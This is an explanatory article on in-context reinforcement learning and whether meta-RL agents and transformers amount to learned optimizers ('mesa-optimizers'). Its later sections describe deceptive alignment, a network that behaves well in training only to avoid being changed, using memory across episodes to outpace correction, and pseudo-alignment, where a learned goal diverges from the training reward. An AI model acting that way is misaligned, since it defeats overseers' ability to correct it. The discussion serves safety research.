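In the Dark Room task, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps to find a hidden goal. It sees only its own coordinates, and it gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal. An expert who knows where the goal is walks straight to it, so the expert's records never show a search or what to do after going to the wrong place. A learning history shows the agent wandering, finding the goal by chance, and getting back to it sooner in later episodes.

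Laskin's group trained one transformer on learning histories and another on expert records alone. The one trained on expert records failed to learn in context on most tasks. When both were given the record of a half-trained agent to start from, the expert-trained transformer improved slightly and then stayed near that agent's level, while the other kept improving until it was close to optimal. The context also had to be long enough to show progress, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. Earlier transformers trained on RL data had used contexts much shorter than one episode, which is probably why they did not learn this way.

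In the dark rooms, Algorithm Distillation matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps, and in a 3D water maze it came within 13%. It did this without acting during training. The recorded algorithm had already done the exploring, so the outer loop could not end exploration too early, as it did in the bandit with a safe arm.

Agents trained by imitation and by reward also learn different things from the same tasks. On one set of ten-armed bandits, the good arms had odd numbers 95% of the time in training and even numbers 95% of the time in testing. RL² did well on the training distribution but not on the reversed one, while the transformer trained to imitate UCB did almost as well as UCB on both. Favouring odd arms was a sound strategy for RL² in training because it earned more reward. UCB treats all arms alike, so the records the transformer learned from contained no such preference.

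One might expect an imitator to learn no faster than the algorithm it copies, but Laskin's transformers learned new tasks with much less experience. A formula in Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps to explain this. A perfect imitator chooses actions with probability

π(aₜ | Hₜ) = Σ_M P(M | Hₜ) P(aₜ | Hₜ, M).

If the recorded agent learns only from Hₜ, the last term is the same for every task M, because the agent has no other information about the task. The sum then reduces to the agent's own choice, and the imitator learns at the agent's speed. But in the dark rooms, Laskin's group used an algorithm with 100 copies of the agent that acted in parallel and shared what they learned. Each record shows one copy, which improves faster than it could from its own experience alone. To predict its actions, the transformer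 has to infer the task from less evidence than the copies had together. Keeping only every tenth episode from a single agent's record had a similar effect.

A long history is expensive for a transformer, since the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. Ma and colleagues bring back the fixed-size memory of recurrent networks but keep the transformer. When the recent history fills up, one transformer compresses it into a short summary c, and a gate like the one in a GRU blends this into the long-term memory z:

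z ← (1 − g)z + g(c + δ).

The gate g lies between 0 and 1, and δ is a learned correction. A second transformer chooses actions from this memory and the most recent steps.

Ma and colleagues tested the memory on a bandit task with 50 pulls, then a stretch of random, unrewarded actions, then 50 more pulls. Ordinary Algorithm Distillation with an equally short context lost its information about the arms and had to explore again. With a longer context, it performed well after interruptions of 50 steps, the length used in training, but much worse after 100 or 200. The version with the compressed memory matched UCB at both lengths. It also generally matched or beat the ordinary version on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, though each of those tests varied only the positions within one kind of task.

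### Early language models on bandits

A model trained on learning histories is trained on thousands of examples of trial and error. Ordinary text contains far fewer, and it rarely records every action and reward. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all released in 2023, on bandit problems described in words. The main problem had five buttons, of which the best gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4.

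With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 saw a list of its past choices and rewards and named the next button to press. In over 60% of runs of 500 presses, it chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again. More presses would not have helped, because GPT-4 couldn't discover that the button was good without trying it again. In a few other set-ups, it made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

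The researchers tried 32 prompt designs, not all of them with GPT-4, and only one led to satisfactory exploration. In that design, they told GPT-4 to balance exploring and exploiting, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the list of results with each button's number of presses and average reward. These counts and averages are the sufficient statistic for a bandit. The LSTMs of Mikulik and colleagues had learned to track this statistic by themselves, but GPT-4 seemed to need it calculated in the prompt.

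The evidence for this last point is thin. In 40 runs of 200 pulls, GPT-4 never chose the best button during the last 100 pulls in about one run with the summary and about five with the full list, a difference that could be due to chance. A player that always picks the button with the best average so far fails in this way in 47% of runs, so this version of GPT-4 was exploring to some extent even with the full list.

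A language model also has expectations that the 2016 agents could not have had, because the arms they chose between were only numbers. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that these semantic priors bias how language models explore and exploit.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) got much better results than Krishnamurthy's study, using small models. They turned text classification into a bandit problem. In one task, Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's message and picks one of 77 categories. It is told only whether it was right, so a wrong guess still leaves 76 possibilities. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights, started at 6.2% correct and reached 72.2% on a separate test set.

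The models barely improved without rewards or with inverted ones. This differs from Min's result with few-shot prompts, where random labels did little harm. The models also learned when the categories had meaningless names such as "label5". On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6%, but without rewards it learned nothing.

However, the model relied on an outside program that deleted wrong guesses from the context and, in the most stable version, showed the model a random tenth of its correct ones each time. The changing selection made the model's guesses vary, which helped it explore. When the context contained every guess with its reward, the models did not learn effectively. When the program removed the wrong guesses, the model was mostly doing ordinary few-shot learning from examples it had found itself, whereas a bandit agent also has to learn from losing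 pulls.

Monea and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, and suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes to learn from them. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model that worked step by step. After each attempt at a problem, they added the answer and its numerical rewards to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping all the failed attempts.

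Their clearest result came from the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 works. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated each step from 0 to 3 by how likely it was to lead to 24, so the rewards contained no outside information. With this method, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% using independent attempts and 47% using repeated self-criticism in words.

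Part of this gain could come from seeing old answers and avoiding them. But when the researchers asked for a different answer each time and gave no rewards, the model did significantly worse. Setting all the rewards to zero also lowered its performance. The prompt did help with exploration, since it alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer. When GPT-4.1 could choose between the two, it still solved 84%.

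The advantage over self-criticism was less clear on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen3-32B improved from 23% to 47% with rewards and to 43% with self-criticism. With its reasoning mode on, it started at 67% and reached 80% with rewards and 83% with self-criticism. In both cases, the two methods differed by about one problem in 30. In ScienceWorld, a set of 30 text-based science tasks where the environment gives the rewards, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with this method than with the alternatives after enough attempts.

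### Training over several attempts

These models had not been trained specifically to learn across attempts. RL is now a common way to train language-model agents, but it usually treats each attempt separately, so the agent gets no credit for learning something that helps on the next one. Two groups have returned to the RL² objective, which adds up rewards over several attempts at the same task.

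*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* calls its system LaMer. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, gets up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting state, and stops when it succeeds. After a failure it writes a note on what went wrong, and the note and the record of the attempt stay in its context. The outer loop also trains the note-writing, using the reward from the next attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three, for LaMer and for the best of four ordinary RL methods trained with the same number of attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

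| | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. The objective makes this trade worthwhile. By default, LaMer multiplies rewards by 0.6 for each further attempt, so if a success is worth 1 point on the first attempt, it is worth 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. LaMer solved 66.4% of the MineSweeper boards within two attempts, so by this measure it earned

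0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 ≈ 0.60 points

per board, and ordinary RL earned about 0.54. If only the first attempt counted, ordinary RL would win by 0.52 to 0.44.

Without its written notes, LaMer solved only 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, which is worse than ordinary RL. On all three tasks, it did slightly better with the notes alone than with both the notes and the record of its earlier attempts. In Webshop, adding the notes to the record made almost no difference. So training over several attempts was not enough on its own in every task. Part of the benefit came from giving the model a short summary, as it did for GPT-4 on the bandits, though here the model wrote the summary itself.

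LaMer also did better than ordinary RL on two kinds of household task that it had not trained on, both set in a text-based simulated home. It succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL. It succeeded 50.2% of the time at putting away two objects, compared with 36.0%. These tasks closely resemble the training tasks, which included heating an object and putting it away.

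Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test of generalization in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two different games, maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The models had three episodes per game and received one point for each success. They had no separate note-writing step, but they could reason before each move and see everything from earlier episodes.

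The table shows how often the model with 8 billion weights succeeded in the third episode.

| | Before this training | Ordinary RL | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Ordinary RL on the same five games more than doubled the success rate in the maze but made the model worse at Mastermind. The meta-RL model kept improving from one episode to the next in both games. After failing the first maze episode, it visited 4.7 new squares on average in the second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary RL and 1.6 before either kind of training. Ordinary RL also produced most of this extra exploration, so the larger difference in success between the two trained models probably comes from how they used what they found.

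On Meta-World, RL²'s success rate had fallen by more than half on new kinds of task. The result here may be better partly because a language model can read what a game is about, so it doesn't have to discover the goal by acting. It has to learn the more general habit of using information from a failed episode in the next one, and this habit can carry over from Wordle to Mastermind.

A larger Qwen3 model, with 14 billion weights, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two test games. The comparison somewhat favours the Qwen model, because Lin and colleagues chose the version from the training run with the best third-episode score on those same games. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, so its score and GPT-4's failures on bandits don't show the limits of the best current models.

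In both studies, the task stayed the same from one attempt to the next. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that when a task changes, old experience in the context can become misleading, and may become useful again if the old conditions return. The 2016 agents learned to handle a simple version of this problem by adjusting how quickly they learned. The benchmark *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests how language-model agents explore and adapt in changing environments.

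### Inside the models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama 3 for the temporal-difference error δ, the prediction error that dopamine is thought to carry. They used a two-step task in which repeating a choice in the same situation always led to the same result. The version with 70 billion weights often learned the best sequence of choices within 30 episodes, though its choices in the first seven were random to help it explore. The version with 8 billion weights stayed near chance.

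The researchers then trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Some correlation would turn up by chance among so many features, but when the researchers switched this one off, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least related to the error did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning.

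In another task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a small grid. Its predictions were better when it saw the true rewards than when it saw random ones, and switching off four error-like features made them worse. Similar features appeared when the model read a random walk through a network of places, with no rewards. The mechanism may therefore track prediction errors in general, which would help explain how training on text could produce it.

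These results show that the language model uses something like a prediction error, but not that it runs Q-learning. Demircan and colleagues compared its choices in the two-step task only with Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that ignores future rewards, and a rule that repeats earlier choices. An algorithm that plans ahead might have fitted the choices just as well, because the links between choices and outcomes never varied.

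Song and colleagues found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B gave significantly more or less attention to earlier answers depending on the reward those answers had received, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others to failures. The researchers did not switch these heads off, so it is unclear how much the heads contribute to learning.

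Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a different mechanism in a three-layer transformer. In the supervised outer loop, the network learned to predict the best move from a given position in a maze, using a record of exploration in that maze. After encountering the reward once or a few times in a new maze, it could usually navigate to it. The network's activations fitted neither the model-free nor the model-based description that many researchers would apply to such behavior. In branching mazes, the activations contained reliable value estimates only within two or three steps of the reward. The network also chose correctly when the experimenters blocked its access to information about the places between its position and the goal, which a planner would need.

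The network did most of its computation before it had to choose a move. Each branching maze had 127 positions, and only six of them, on the way from the entrance to the reward, required a left or right turn. Everywhere else, the correct move was back towards the entrance. As the network read the record, it marked the remembered steps that lay on the route to the reward. When it had to choose, it searched for a marked memory of its current position. If it found one, it took the turn stored there, and otherwise it went back. In open grids, it instead computed the direction of the goal from its memories and headed that way, often taking shortcuts through squares that were not in the record.

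Fang and Rajan contrast this with earlier studies that inferred planning from behavior alone, including Wang's two-step experiment of 2016. Their network is small and learned from correct answers instead of rewards, so the 2016 agents may have worked differently. But their network shows that it is possible to make the same choices as a planner by looking up results worked out while reading the history.

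## Was the inner algorithm an optimizer in its own right, a mesa-optimizer?

Fang and Rajan's network chose as a planner would, but it did not plan ahead. The difference matters to AI safety researchers who worry that training could produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the standard version of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and named the 2016 agents as the closest thing to such a network in existing research.

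### A definition by internal search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A chess program that compares thousands of lines of play is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in the bottle only as a result of a person's search for a shape that would do so. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap, since the search took place during training and the finished network only applies the result.

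The definition therefore concerns how a system works inside, and good results alone can't show that a system meets it.

Training searches through possible weights, so the outer loop is always an optimizer. If it finds a network that also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the outer loop the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*. The programmers choose the base objective, which in RL is usually the expected return. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search optimizes. Nobody specifies it, and the outer loop keeps it only because it led to good scores in training. Making the two objectives match is the problem of inner alignment. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the kind of algorithm that the network as a whole runs, not a smaller agent hidden inside it.

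"Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer instead of above it. In meta-optimization, the task itself is to optimize something, as in the 2016 work of Andrychowicz and colleagues, where one network was trained to adjust another network's weights. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, and the network optimizes because this happens to help.

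Meta-RL falls somewhere between the two. A bandit agent's task is to collect coins, but the trainer has picked a task distribution on which an agent can't do well without learning. Hubinger and colleagues described the work of Wang's and Duan's groups as an attempt to get meta-learning through mesa-optimization, and called such research "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". They reported that the two groups claimed to have produced networks with their own learning procedures, but did not say that these procedures involved search. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and thought one would be hard to recognize because networks are difficult to interpret and "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

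### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why an outer loop might produce a network that searches. The main one, which they illustrate with a small model, is that search works well when there is a lot of variety.

The model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. An environment has N different instances, such as N mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. The outer loop has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network for particular instances, or on building a network that does x bits of optimization itself whenever it meets an instance. Building that ability costs f(x) bits. The outer loop has to divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among all N instances, while the network can apply all of its x bits to the instance in front of it.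 The best x is therefore

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], where f(x) cannot exceed P.

Hubinger and colleagues leave the model in this general form. If, for example, P = 100 and f(x) = x², the total is highest at x = N/2, up to a limit of x = 10, where the budget runs out.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
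| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search adds only 1% to the total with two mazes but doubles it with 20. In the 20-maze case, devoting the outer loop's whole budget to search gives the best result.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that the instances have nothing in common. If a single tuned policy worked for every instance, the outer loop would not have to divide its effort, and the best x would be only 0.5 however many instances there were. Bandits are much closer to this case, because machines differ in which arm is better but the same rule for turning wins and losses into the next pull suits all of them.

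The result also depends on how many bits it takes to build search. With f(x) = x², a little search takes few bits. But half a search algorithm may be useless, so building any search at all could take a fixed number of bits. If that number is 60, so that f(x) = 60 + x² for any x above zero, search gives no net benefit until there are 16 instances. In the model, f(x) is also the same whatever the number of instances, and the outer loop finds the best x. In practice, gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path of networks that each do a little better than the last. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this separately as the "reachability" of a mesa-optimizer. In the safe-arm bandit, the outer loop failed to find even a good way to explore.

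The gap that matters most for meta-RL is that the x in the formula covers any narrowing of the options the network does while it runs, and search is only one way to narrow them. In Wang's eleven-armed bandit, one pull of the informative arm reveals which of the other ten arms is the target. That pull reduces ten possible policies to one, a gain of about 3.3 bits, and the agent doesn't need to search. The model is a good argument that varied tasks favour networks that adapt as they run, but it does not show that they will adapt by searching.

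Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure for simplicity to favour mesa-optimizers and pressure for speed to work against them. A general method for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze. An outer loop that favours simple solutions might therefore produce a method that solves all mazes, even if the network trained on only one. But search takes time whenever the network uses it, so if the network must answer quickly, it is better to work out the answers in training and store them.

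### Memory across episodes

Memory reduces the pressure for speed because a recurrent network can store intermediate results in its activations and continue a calculation from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected memory to make mesa-optimizers more likely. They added that keeping state across episodes as well would allow longer-term learning, but called such a design "currently completely hypothetical".

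Taken literally, this is wrong, because RL² had kept its activations from one episode to the next since 2016. Hubinger and colleagues discuss RL² in the same paper, so they probably had a longer-lived memory in mind. RL² clears its activations at the end of each lifetime, and the outer loop changes the weights only after a batch of many lifetimes, so the activations never carry over from before a weight update to after it.

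A later passage in their paper, about a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed, supports this reading. They call this behavior *deceptive alignment*, and suggest that memory across episodes would let such a network build on its earlier thinking faster than weight updates could correct its goal. This requires the memory to outlast at least some of the updates. That already happened to some extent in 2019, because common RL methods updated a recurrent agent's weights every few steps in the middle of an episode without clearing its memory. The scenario would also need a memory that lasted through a large part of training, which the 2016 agents did not have.

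### The argument of August 2020

The connection between meta-RL and mesa-optimization got little attention until August 2020, when Adam Scholl posted notes on an online forum for AI safety about an interview with Matthew Botvinick. Botvinick had described how his group at DeepMind trained a recurrent network with one learning algorithm and saw a second one emerge "out of thin air". Scholl took this as tentative evidence for mesa-optimization. The post became one of the forum's most highly rated, and several readers wrote that it made them more worried.

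Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result followed from basic RL theory. A bandit player can't see which arm is better, so every good policy has to depend on what earlier pulls returned. An RL algorithm that works will find such a policy, which will look like learning. Shah compared this to an agent that plays the video game Pong, where nobody is surprised that the agent looks at the ball before it moves the paddle.

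Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. The odds that a network searches change by the factor

P(agent learns the bandit | it searches) / P(agent learns the bandit | it does not search).

If successful training would produce this behaviour in either case, the factor is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Shah objected only to treating the result as new evidence about search, and did not dispute that the network had learned a learning algorithm that ran in its activations. If "mesa-optimization" instead meant any learning without weight changes, Shah thought there was nothing to discover, because any generally intelligent agent produced by deep RL would have to learn while acting.

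Scholl was not fully convinced, and asked why the DeepMind researchers, most of whom had published on machine learning before, had been surprised if the result was so obvious. Shah had no good explanation and accepted their surprise as some evidence against the claim that any RL researcher would have expected the result. But Shah noted that Duan's group had described nearly the same finding as an approach they had got to work, without presenting it as a surprise.

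The 2016 results were informative, but about the outer loop. In theory, the best policy depends on history, but training often fails to find that policy. Only 14 of Wang's 50 networks mastered the simulated Harlow task, and RL² usually didn't learn to explore in the safe-arm bandit. Training could come close to the Gittins strategy on many bandits, which was useful evidence about what outer loops can find. The word "spontaneous" is also too strong. Nobody wrote the inner algorithm, but the researchers chose tasks that required one and gave the network the rewards it needed.

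Scholl also pointed to two more specific pieces of evidence, but neither is strong. First, Wang's group had interpreted behavior on the two-step task as a sign of look-ahead planning, which sounds like search, but Akam and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that fixed rules can produce the planner's pattern of choices in that task. Second, it was hard to imagine how RL² could find its way through new mazes without searching. But RL² already had most of its advantage over random movement on its first attempt, when it had not yet seen the target and so could not plan a route to it. Fang and Rajan later showed that a network can find its way back to a goal from marked memories.

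Scholl also argued that if dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex as Wang's group proposed, and the prefrontal cortex searches, then the same kind of training has already produced a system that searches. This argument does not depend on what happens inside a small LSTM. But it requires both premises, and experiments have not yet established whether dopamine trains the prefrontal network at all.

Evan Hubinger largely agreed with Shah. He found nothing new in the post and did not regard it as evidence about mesa-optimization, because it contained no information about the networks' internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 statement that such research came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two positions are compatible. The 2019 statement compared training set-ups, and meta-RL combined many features that should favour search, including varied tasks and a network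 with memory. Hubinger's 2020 comment was about whether anyone had found search in the trained networks, and nobody had looked for it.

Nevan Wichers, another participant, suggested that the network might need only a simple rule. In Harlow's task, it could pick the image that had brought the most reward over the last ten steps 90% of the time, and otherwise pick at random. It could follow this rule without considering alternatives or predicting consequences. Gwern replied that the researchers had argued for something more capable, a network that performs the amortized Bayesian inference that Ortega and colleagues had described. Repeating whatever won last is not optimal on a bandit, and the agents did better than that.

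Two months later, the study by Mikulik and colleagues supported Gwern's description. (Vladimir Mikulik had also worked on the 2019 paper with Hubinger.) But the description doesn't help the case for search, because the better it fits, the more of the calculation took place in training, leaving less for the network to work out when it acts.

Hubinger and colleagues had used evolution as their example, with natural selection as the base optimizer and the human brain as the mesa-optimizer. The theory of Wang's group puts both optimizers inside one brain, with dopamine as the base optimizer and the prefrontal cortex as the mesa-optimizer. Steven Byrnes, who writes on brain-like AI, did not think "mesa-optimizer" described the brain well at this level, and preferred "steered optimizer". This was Byrnes's term for a learner whose goals another part of the system keeps adjusting throughout its life,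 using rewards and other signals. A mesa-optimizer's goal, by contrast, is fixed when training ends. The 2016 agents reached that point when the researchers froze their weights, but the brain never does.

### Search and control

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, at first took Scholl's post as strong evidence that mesa-optimization was common. After Shah's reply, Demski considered it only weak evidence, but was still much more inclined than before to expect inner alignment problems. Demski described a spectrum from good models of a task to general-purpose learning algorithms, and saw no reason for AI systems to stop moving along it. Demski also noted that such systems might not count as mesa-optimizers under a definition based on search.

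Demski's *Selection vs Control* had already distinguished two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many candidates and compare their scores, as a chess program does. A control process acts on the world directly and has only one chance at each moment, as a thermostat does. The definition in the 2019 paper covers only selection. A network that nudges its choices towards reward without listing and comparing alternatives would count as a controller.

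Demski thought that a learned RL algorithm, unlike a thermostat, could be dangerous even if it never searched in the strict sense, because it might still adapt to new situations and find unexpected ways to earn reward. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues is compatible with this view. They say their real concern is a system that pushes the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search makes such an objective likely, but add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

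Demski also asked why an outer loop would build a second learning algorithm when it already is one. Hubinger answered that the outer loop can only use a reward after the agent has acted, so any learning that good actions depend on has to happen inside the network. Another participant replied that an RL algorithm could in principle update the weights after every step, and thought the problem was that gradient descent is a clumsy way to keep track of a task. A small step in the weights may not lead to the right new behaviour, while activations can jump to any state that a new observation requires. Gwern answered that a narrow algorithm can be far more efficient than a general one, and the inner algorithm only has to handle one family of tasks. The experiments fit this well. Wang's agents learned from linked arms faster than general bandit methods could, and then did worse when the arms were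 independent.

None of these answers requires a sharp distinction between a learning algorithm and a good model of the task. Demski gives an example in which the weather is usually sunny, but rain always lasts two days. A network with frozen weights will predict rain after the first rainy day. If rainy spells vary in length, and each further day of rain makes the next more likely, the network will predict rain more and more confidently as a spell goes on, as if it were learning. If the pattern of the weather changes from time to time, the network has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and at some point it begins to resemble a general-purpose learner. Demski did not know whether the RL agents were closer to learning algorithms or to good models of their tasks.

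### Does counting wins amount to search?

On a bandit the strict definition can at least be tried out. Suppose that a network's activations hold the wins and losses of each arm and the number of pulls left. It could choose the next pull in several ways:

- It could apply a stored rule that leads directly from these numbers to an arm.
- It could give each arm a score, as the Gittins strategy does, and take the arm with the higher score.
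- It could work through possible future wins and losses and choose the pull with the best expected total, as in the recursion for Vₙ.

The recursion, the stored rule and the comparison of scores can all produce exactly the same pulls. The recursion is clearly a search, unlike the stored rule. The comparison of scores is a borderline case because the network scores its options and takes the best. An image classifier also scores every label and picks the highest, yet Hubinger and colleagues do not count ordinary classifiers as optimizers. If choosing the larger of two stored numbers were enough, nearly every neural network would qualify.

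A rough calculation suggests that the 2016 bandit agents were very unlikely to be running the full recursion. With two independent arms and 100 pulls, a player can face about 4.4 million combinations of wins and losses, and an exact planner would have to evaluate all of them before the first pull. Wang's LSTM had 48 units and did roughly 10,000 multiplications per pull, or about a million over all 100 pulls. It could perhaps have looked a step or two ahead, but a stored rule needs much less computation and would do almost as well.

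The way the network updates its record is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters for those that reduce an error. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, V ← V + α(r − V), fits this description because each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(r − V)². But if α is 1 for the first pull of an arm, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, V is just the number of wins divided by the number of pulls. After a win, a loss and a win, for example, it has gone from 1 to ½ to ⅔. The same updates can be described as optimization or as keeping a tally, so the distinction between optimizers and other procedures has no clear meaning for one this simple.

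It is also hard to identify an objective represented inside the bandit agents. Wang's network output an estimate of the reward still to come, which might look like one, but the outer loop used that estimate in training to judge actions the agent had already taken. The agent chose an arm by sampling from the probabilities in its other output, not by comparing estimates for the two arms. The bandit agents had therefore learned a learning algorithm, but they probably weren't mesa-optimizers in the strict sense. The larger agents had more room for search, but we can't tell from their scores alone whether they searched.

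### A recurrent agent that plans

The best evidence of learned search comes from agents that play Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays stuck, and looking ahead gives a large advantage. Unlike in a bandit problem, the agent sees the full state of the puzzle and doesn't have to learn which task it faces. Researchers can therefore study search separately from the adaptation that is the focus of meta-RL.

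In January 2019, five months before the paper on mesa-optimization, Arthur Guez and others at DeepMind described an agent trained by model-free RL on hundreds of thousands of Sokoban levels. Its network had three recurrent layers, with units arranged like the squares of the board, and ran through all three layers three times before each move. It had no built-in model of the game and no planning program. It solved about 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. When the experimenters made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved more of the hard levels. Waiting wouldn't help a network that only reacted to the board, because the board doesn't change while the agent stands still.

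This kind of behaviour suggests planning but can't prove it. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and others reproduced the agent and found that it had learned to give itself extra time in difficult positions, often by walking in circles before it touched a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. It did this less when the experimenters let it wait first. They could also predict its future moves from its activations and change them by editing those activations.

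Thomas Bush and others looked for the plans themselves in 2025. For each square, they trained linear probes to read from the activations whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the probes showed a whole route across the board before the agent had moved. As the network ran, paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and when a path was blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. Altering the activations on certain squares could make the agent follow a different route, so the plans influenced its moves. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra steps. Bush's group compared the procedure to a bidirectional search that works on many paths at once.

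Later in 2025, Taufeeque and others traced part of this procedure to particular weights. Some groups of units each represent pushing a box in one direction. The connections between them extend a path one square at a time, which requires some knowledge of where each push leads. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so that an alternative can replace them.

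This is much stronger evidence than anything from the bandit experiments, because it concerns the network's internals and includes interventions. Model-free RL, the same kind of outer loop that Wang and Duan used, produced a network that builds and revises plans. The result also fits two of Hubinger's predictions, since the agent trained on a very varied set of puzzles and used its memory to continue a calculation from one step to the next.

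There is good evidence that the Sokoban agent searches, but whether it meets the whole definition of a mesa-optimizer is less certain. The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective for scoring candidates, and these studies provide more evidence about how paths grow than about how the network values them. The network starts paths at the target squares, so its goal may be built into the way it searches, without a separate measure of success. Its layout also made this kind of search easier to learn, since each unit has a place on the board and passes signals to its neighbours. A plain LSTM with 48 units has neither this layout nor several rounds of computation per move, so the Sokoban agent shows that training can produce search but not that the agents of 2016 searched.

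### A second meaning of the term

From 2023, many machine learning researchers met the word "mesa-optimization" in a different sense. Johannes von Oswald and others used it for a process in which a transformer, as it reads its input, sets up a learning problem and solves it by optimization. They trained small transformers to predict sequences in which each item sᵢ is a list of numbers. The next item came from multiplying sᵢ by a hidden table of numbers W and adding some noise, and each sequence had a new W. The trained networks seemed to pair each item with its successor and then take steps that reduced the error

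½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Wsᵢ‖².

The W in this formula exists only implicitly in the activations, as in the earlier work on gradient descent in transformers.

In one respect, this is closer to the 2019 definition than a bandit agent is. A network that improves its estimate of W step by step is searching through possible parameters, and the error is a recognizable objective. But the network may not represent that error anywhere, since its weights only need to encode the steps that reduce it. The more important difference is that the network searches for a good prediction of the next item, which is also what its training rewards. It does not choose among actions or plans, and the study gave no sign that it pursued any outcome in the world. Hubinger and colleagues worried about optimization that could aim at something other than the base objective once conditions changed.

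A paper that reports "mesa-optimization" in a transformer may therefore have no bearing on the original worry. Von Oswald's group also designed a "mesa-layer", which solves this kind of prediction problem directly. By the older definition, such a layer is nearly the opposite of a mesa-optimizer, because people built the optimization in on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that hard-coded optimization might make mesa-optimizers less likely, since a network that already contains a strong optimizer gains less from learning another.

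## Did the learned algorithms pursue goals other than the training reward?

Learned search is harmless if the network searches for what its designers wanted. The worry about mesa-optimizers therefore also depends on the mesa-objective differing from the base objective, even though the network did well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this *pseudo-alignment*.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a hypothetical agent that learns to reach doors in mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Later the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If it goes to a blue door, it is robustly aligned, but if it skilfully navigates to a red object, it was only pseudo-aligned. It may also get lost, which would be a failure of skill.

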